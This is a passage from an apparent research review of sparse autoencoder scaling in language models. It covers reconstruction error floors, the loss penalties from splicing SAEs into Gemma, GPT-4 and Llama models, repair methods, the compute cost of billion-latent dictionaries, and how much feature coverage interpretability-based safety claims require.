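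Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit an error floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a power law without one at each layer and compared the exponents at an L0 of 50. Error fell more slowly with width at layers with higher curvature. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

Curvature changes gradually with depth, so anything else that changes with depth could produce a similar correlation. To check, they held out blocks of consecutive layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers, leaving out the immediate neighbors. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave an R² of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model. The best formula based only on depth gave −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative score is worse than guessing the average. However, after they removed a smooth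 depth trend fitted to all the layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature couldn't predict the remaining variation. The result also comes from only two closely related models.

Six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of enough different widths to fit a floor. In both models, the floors ranked in the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension. Random orderings would match in both models one time in 36, so the match is only suggestive. At the three layers of the 2B model, including a floor in the formula gave nearly the same exponent each time, between 0.38 and 0.40. Without a floor, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. This suggests that the apparent slowdown at the more curved layers came from a higher floor.

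Engels and colleagues did their main breakdown of the error at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Of the three layers studied in that model, layer 20 has the highest intrinsic dimension and the highest fitted error floor, so their figures may overstate the error that persists at other layers.

In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature are correlated. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds, each with between 4 and 16 dimensions and a chosen curvature. They trained TopK SAEs on them with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

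These regressions cover only curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. A d-dimensional manifold can bend in up to d(d+1)/2 extra directions, so d + d(d+1)/2 active latents are enough to cover the flat part and the main effect of the bending. That is 27 latents for six dimensions, which is within the limit of 32, and 35 for seven, which exceeds it. At the six Gemma layers, the intrinsic dimension is roughly 15 to 26, which would require at least 135 active latents, far more than an L0 of 50 provides.

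Zaher and colleagues argue that, at such a low L0, curvature leaves an error that even unlimited latents can't remove, but curvature can explain only a slow decline in error, not a permanent floor. A few latents span a flat surface, and a curved manifold departs from it by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance. With more latents, the nearest one is closer and the gap is smaller, and in an infinitely wide SAE the gap disappears. By a standard estimate for smooth surfaces, the squared error from the gap falls as n^(−4/d) for n latents on a d-dimensional manifold. Halving it would take about 13 times as many latents in 15 dimensions and about 90 times as many in 26. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that width reduces this error "only slowly" and leave the infinite limit open.

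### Changing the SAE instead of widening it

An encoder selects latents in a single step, so its selection may be poor even if the dictionary is good. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries from Gemma Scope and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths. With the same number of active latents per token, the total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If nonlinear error is introduced error, most of it doesn't come from the encoder's selection of latents.

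*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger gain from a similar search on much smaller SAEs, with 4,096 latents and 512-dimensional activations. The search reduced the length of the error by 15–25%, or roughly 28–44% in squared error, so those encoders were far from optimal. The dictionaries all had the same width, so the result doesn't show whether a better search would lower the floor or only shift the whole curve down.

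Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error using information from earlier in the network. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of layer 20's attention and feedforward parts. SAE reconstructions of these three components predicted 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. This helps researchers trace where an error came from but leaves most of the error unexplained.

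For the lasting linear error, they suggest adding a small dense channel to the SAE, which would carry a few directions without a sparsity limit. The channel has to be small, because an unrestricted one could copy the whole activation and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. Zaher and colleagues propose replacing fixed directions with local ones that follow the curve of a manifold. Both changes would remove some of the simplicity that makes SAEs useful, since a person would have to interpret the dense channel or the changing directions as well as the latents.

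## What does the error cost the model, and could a frontier model be fully covered?

When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on an SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Researchers can remove up to about half of such a drop in performance with little compute, but mostly by compensating for the missing information without explaining it. Learning a frontier model's rare features at just one layer would probably take thousands of times more compute than training Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

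### The baseline decides the score

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Researchers often score an SAE by comparing the spliced model with zero-ablation, which means replacing the activation with zeros:

share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, but with the SAE spliced in, the model's loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

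Both figures describe the same increase in loss. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys almost everything the model has computed, so the resulting loss, L_zero, is very high and even a poor SAE scores well. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats and zero-ablation raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that the SAE raises the loss by 0.18 nats. If the baseline raised the loss by only 1 nat, the same SAE would score 82%. Loss falls slowly as pretraining compute grows, so 0.18 nats can correspond to most of the compute in a training run. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider the comparison with pretraining compute more natural.

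The damage looks smaller on exam scores. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three Gemma 2 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Splicing in an SAE lowered the score from 49.3% to 44.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 70.0% to 64.2% for the 9-billion model and from 72.1% to 70.9% for the 27-billion model. The spliced 9-billion model still scored far higher than the intact 2-billion one. The largest model's score fell the least, even though Chen and colleagues suggest that SAEs on larger models start with a bigger loss penalty. Answering multiple-choice questions may not require much of the information that the SAE drops.

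### Which errors do the damage?

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty follows a power law in the reconstruction error when L0 is fixed and only the width varies. Wider dictionaries therefore reduce the penalty predictably, but if the error levels off, the penalty should too. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower penalty than other types with the same error, so the penalty depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

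Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error, the part that a linear map of the activation can't predict, is noise that the model ignores. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, spliced in the result and measured how much of the penalty disappeared. Each part accounted for a share of the penalty roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for linear error. Nonlinear error makes up more than half of the total error at a million latents on this layer, so it probably causes about half of the penalty there, and widening the dictionary further would do little to reduce that half.

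SAE errors also seemed unusually harmful for their size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, and found that the reconstruction raised the model's loss more (recounted in Engels et al.). This raised the concern that SAEs systematically lose the information the model relies on most.

The random point may have been too easy a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction mostly misses the directions in which activations normally vary, so the model may barely respond to it. An earlier reply used directions from one real activation toward another, but Lee (2024) points out that this involves subtracting the original activation. This weakens whatever the activation already represented, which could do damage by itself. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim,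 2024) introduced a baseline that avoids this problem, and against it the SAE errors no longer looked abnormally harmful.

Their result removes the evidence that SAE errors are worse than other realistic changes of the same size. But it doesn't reduce the penalty, and it is for GPT-2, so larger models could still behave as Gurnee feared.

### Do repairs explain more or hide the error?

Standard SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with end-to-end training, which also penalizes the SAE for changing the model's next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence.

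End-to-end training takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of training six SAEs on a middle layer. Running the model both with and without the SAE, then backward to compute gradients, takes four times as much compute as a single forward pass. Those passes can't stop at the middle layer, which doubles the compute, and the six SAEs can't share stored activations, which multiplies it by six. Altogether, running the language model can take up to 48 times as much compute.

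Karvonen instead trained SAEs in the usual way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the loss penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. They trained these matrices on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. The penalty fell by 30–55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. On MMLU, the adapted models recovered between a quarter and a third of the points lost to splicing, though the largest model's gain was about the size of the measurement error.

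The LoRA repair doesn't explain any more of the activation. If the new matrices are only in layers after the SAE, the activation, the latents and the reconstruction all stay the same, and so does the FVU. Training only adapts the later layers to a degraded input. With TopK SAEs, Chen and colleagues sometimes adapted the earlier layers as well, which changes the activations themselves, so the SAE describes a slightly different model. The adapted model's later activations were slightly closer to the original model's than they were with the SAE alone, so the repair doesn't seem to work by replacing the original computation with an unrelated one.

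Fine-tuning the SAE seems mostly to fix an easily corrected error, although it could in principle explain more by shifting the SAE's limited capacity toward information the model uses. Karvonen found that a rank-2 LoRA correction to the SAE gave more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning, and that combining different repairs added little. This suggests that the repairs all fix the same error, and a correction that small is unlikely to give the SAE many new features. Tests of the latents gave mixed results. Some SAEs, for example, became better at representing a known concept with a single latent but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that latents from end-to-end SAEs don't influence the model's output more than latents from ordinary SAEs do.

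If this reading is right, a good part of the penalty comes from a simple distortion, and the penalty would be a poor measure of how many features are missing. But Karvonen and, separately, Chen and colleagues report reductions of at most 55% for single SAEs, so at least 45% of the penalty remained in those tests.

The loss also rises quickly when researchers splice in SAEs at several layers, which they would need to do to describe a whole computation in terms of latents. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and 50 active per token. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. With one set of five, it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Adapting the model lowered the loss to 2.45 nats for three SAEs and 2.78 for seven. Without such adaptation, researchers who trace computations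 through SAEs usually include the error as an extra term that nobody can interpret.

### How many features are missing?

Rare features hardly affect the average loss, just as they hardly affect the FVU, so researchers have to look for missing concepts directly.

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that mentioned a concept and had Claude describe the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any description specifically matched the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

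Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues conclude that an SAE would need around a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

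The dead latents look fixable. In Anthropic's SAEs, the dead share rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Only 7% were dead in OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, so it had more live latents than Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE despite being about half as wide. Gao and colleagues kept latents alive by initializing each latent's encoder and decoder to point in the same direction, and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the leftover error.

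In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah argued that even this SAE was "only scratching the surface". It had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, while Claude had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighborhood must have at least a hundred such places, so the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE's roughly 13 million, or more than a billion.

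This argument is rough, because a model could represent a coffee shop by combining more general features. Commenters on the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reached lower numbers by guessing that Claude 3 Sonnet has about 70 billion parameters. One suggested about 67 million features, the square of the likely activation size. Another estimated 500 million, supposing that such a model memorizes 6 billion bits of information and that each feature holds 12 bits. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. Templeton and colleagues say they have no estimate and don't know how they would recognize a complete set of features.

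### What would a billion latents cost?

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Going from 12 million live latents to 1 billion is about an 83-fold increase. Templeton and colleagues suggest that each feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, so the data would also have to grow 83-fold. Compute would then grow about 6,900-fold (83 × 83).

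Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before its error stopped improving grew more slowly than its number of latents n, as n^0.65. At that rate, 83 times more latents would need only 18 times more tokens, or about a fifth as many per latent, and compute would grow about 1,500-fold. But they say this trend "must break at some point", because the amount of training per latent would otherwise approach zero.

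| Assumption | Latents | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data grows with live latents | 83× | 83× | 6,900× |
| Data grows as n^0.65 | 83× | 18× | 1,500× |
| Data grows with live latents, and only 7% are dead | 32× | 83× | 2,700× |

The first two rows assume that 65% of latents would still be dead. The last row assumes OpenAI's much lower rate, so the dictionary needs about 1.08 billion latents in total, 32 times as many as Anthropic's 34 million.

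The SAE would also be much larger than the language model. Each latent has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, so with 8,192-dimensional activations, a billion latents need about 16 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as in a 70-billion-parameter model. If each parameter took the same compute to train per token, the SAE would match the language model's training compute after less than 0.5% as many tokens. Skipping inactive latents in the decoder saves some compute, but a standard encoder still has to score every latent on every token.

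Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model, and concluded that this "won't be tenable." The extra compute also would not remove the floor on reconstruction error that OpenAI's scaling law predicts at fixed L0.

### Could SAEs be made cheaper?

Templeton and colleagues suggested that SAEs could be trained more efficiently by using less compute per latent or by learning rare features from less data. Olah wrote in the July 2024 update that methods orders of magnitude more efficient didn't seem impossible, but were very uncertain.

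To save compute, they proposed a mixture of experts, a network that divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Many language models already have this structure. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) describes SAEs that use it in a model with 128 experts per layer. A component called the router chooses eight of these experts for each token. Each expert has its own small dictionary, and the SAE scores only the latents in the eight chosen dictionaries, or one sixteenth of all the latents if the dictionaries are equal in size.

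So far the saving is only in the number of calculations, and the current implementation isn't any faster. Even a full sixteenfold speedup would only cut the 6,900-fold increase to about 430-fold. The SAE would also still need enough text for each rare feature to appear.

Koriagin and colleagues studied the data problem in November 2026 by storing a limited set of activations and training on it repeatedly. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 at their largest training budget, with almost no loss in explained variance. Reusing activations also saves the compute needed to rerun the language model, but the SAE still has to process the same total number of activations. For a very wide SAE, that processing probably takes most of the compute.

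The number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's width, at about 1,250 per latent. If that ratio held for an SAE with a billion latents, thousands of times wider than any tested, it would need more than a trillion distinct activations. Storing them for Llama-3.1 8B would take about 10 petabytes.

Repeating the stored data also can't supply a feature that isn't in it. If a feature appears on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, a set of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A set of a billion activations would have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-billion feature. Koriagin and colleagues chose the size of their sets by explained variance. Rare features contribute very little to explained variance, so finding them may take more data than this rule suggests.

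Reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to when training is finished. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares the dictionaries that SAEs learn from different random starting points. In a small model trained on arithmetic, the error stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, but the dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. If large SAEs behave similarly, estimates of training length based on when the error levels off, such as the n^0.65 trend, could be far too low for learning reproducible features.

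### Does safety work need full coverage?

Looking only for features in a chosen subject takes less compute. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used about 9,000 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned an existing SAE with about 16,000 latents on that text. Its latents covered noticeably more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection. This works because a concept that is extremely rare in general text can be fairly common in text about its subject.

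Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether such SAEs are useful. They trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, then used SAE latents to find and remove its reliance on gender. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 12.5% higher with the specialized SAEs than with the general ones. These experiments used models with at most about 2 billion parameters and concepts far more common than Olah's coffee shops.

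One commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* takes this approach further, arguing that researchers need to separate out only the features they care about and should train SAEs on plenty of text that contains them. The post itself is more pessimistic about finding particular features. Anthropic listed 22 safety-related latents for its 1-million-latent SAE, and the post found related latents for only seven of them in the list for the 34-million-latent SAE. But Anthropic listed only a selection of each SAE's latents, and another commenter was 80% confident that searching the full dictionary would turn up more matches.

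The big AI companies haven't settled how much coverage is necessary. In the published 2025 version of their paper, OpenAI's researchers hypothesize that faithfully representing a model like GPT-4 will require many features. Anthropic's 2024 papers cite the cost of finding them all as a reason to look for better methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 team still considered how much the information SAEs miss matters in practice to be an open problem.

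How much of the model an SAE must cover depends on the safety claim. To detect when a model is processing text about biological weapons, researchers need a few reliable latents, which a specialized SAE could provide. Templeton and colleagues also hoped for stronger assurances, such as high confidence that a model won't give dangerous advice as long as certain features stay inactive. That requires knowing that neither a missing feature nor anything in the unexplained error could produce such advice. They also value SAEs for revealing features that nobody thought to look for, and a search limited to chosen subjects would miss some of those.
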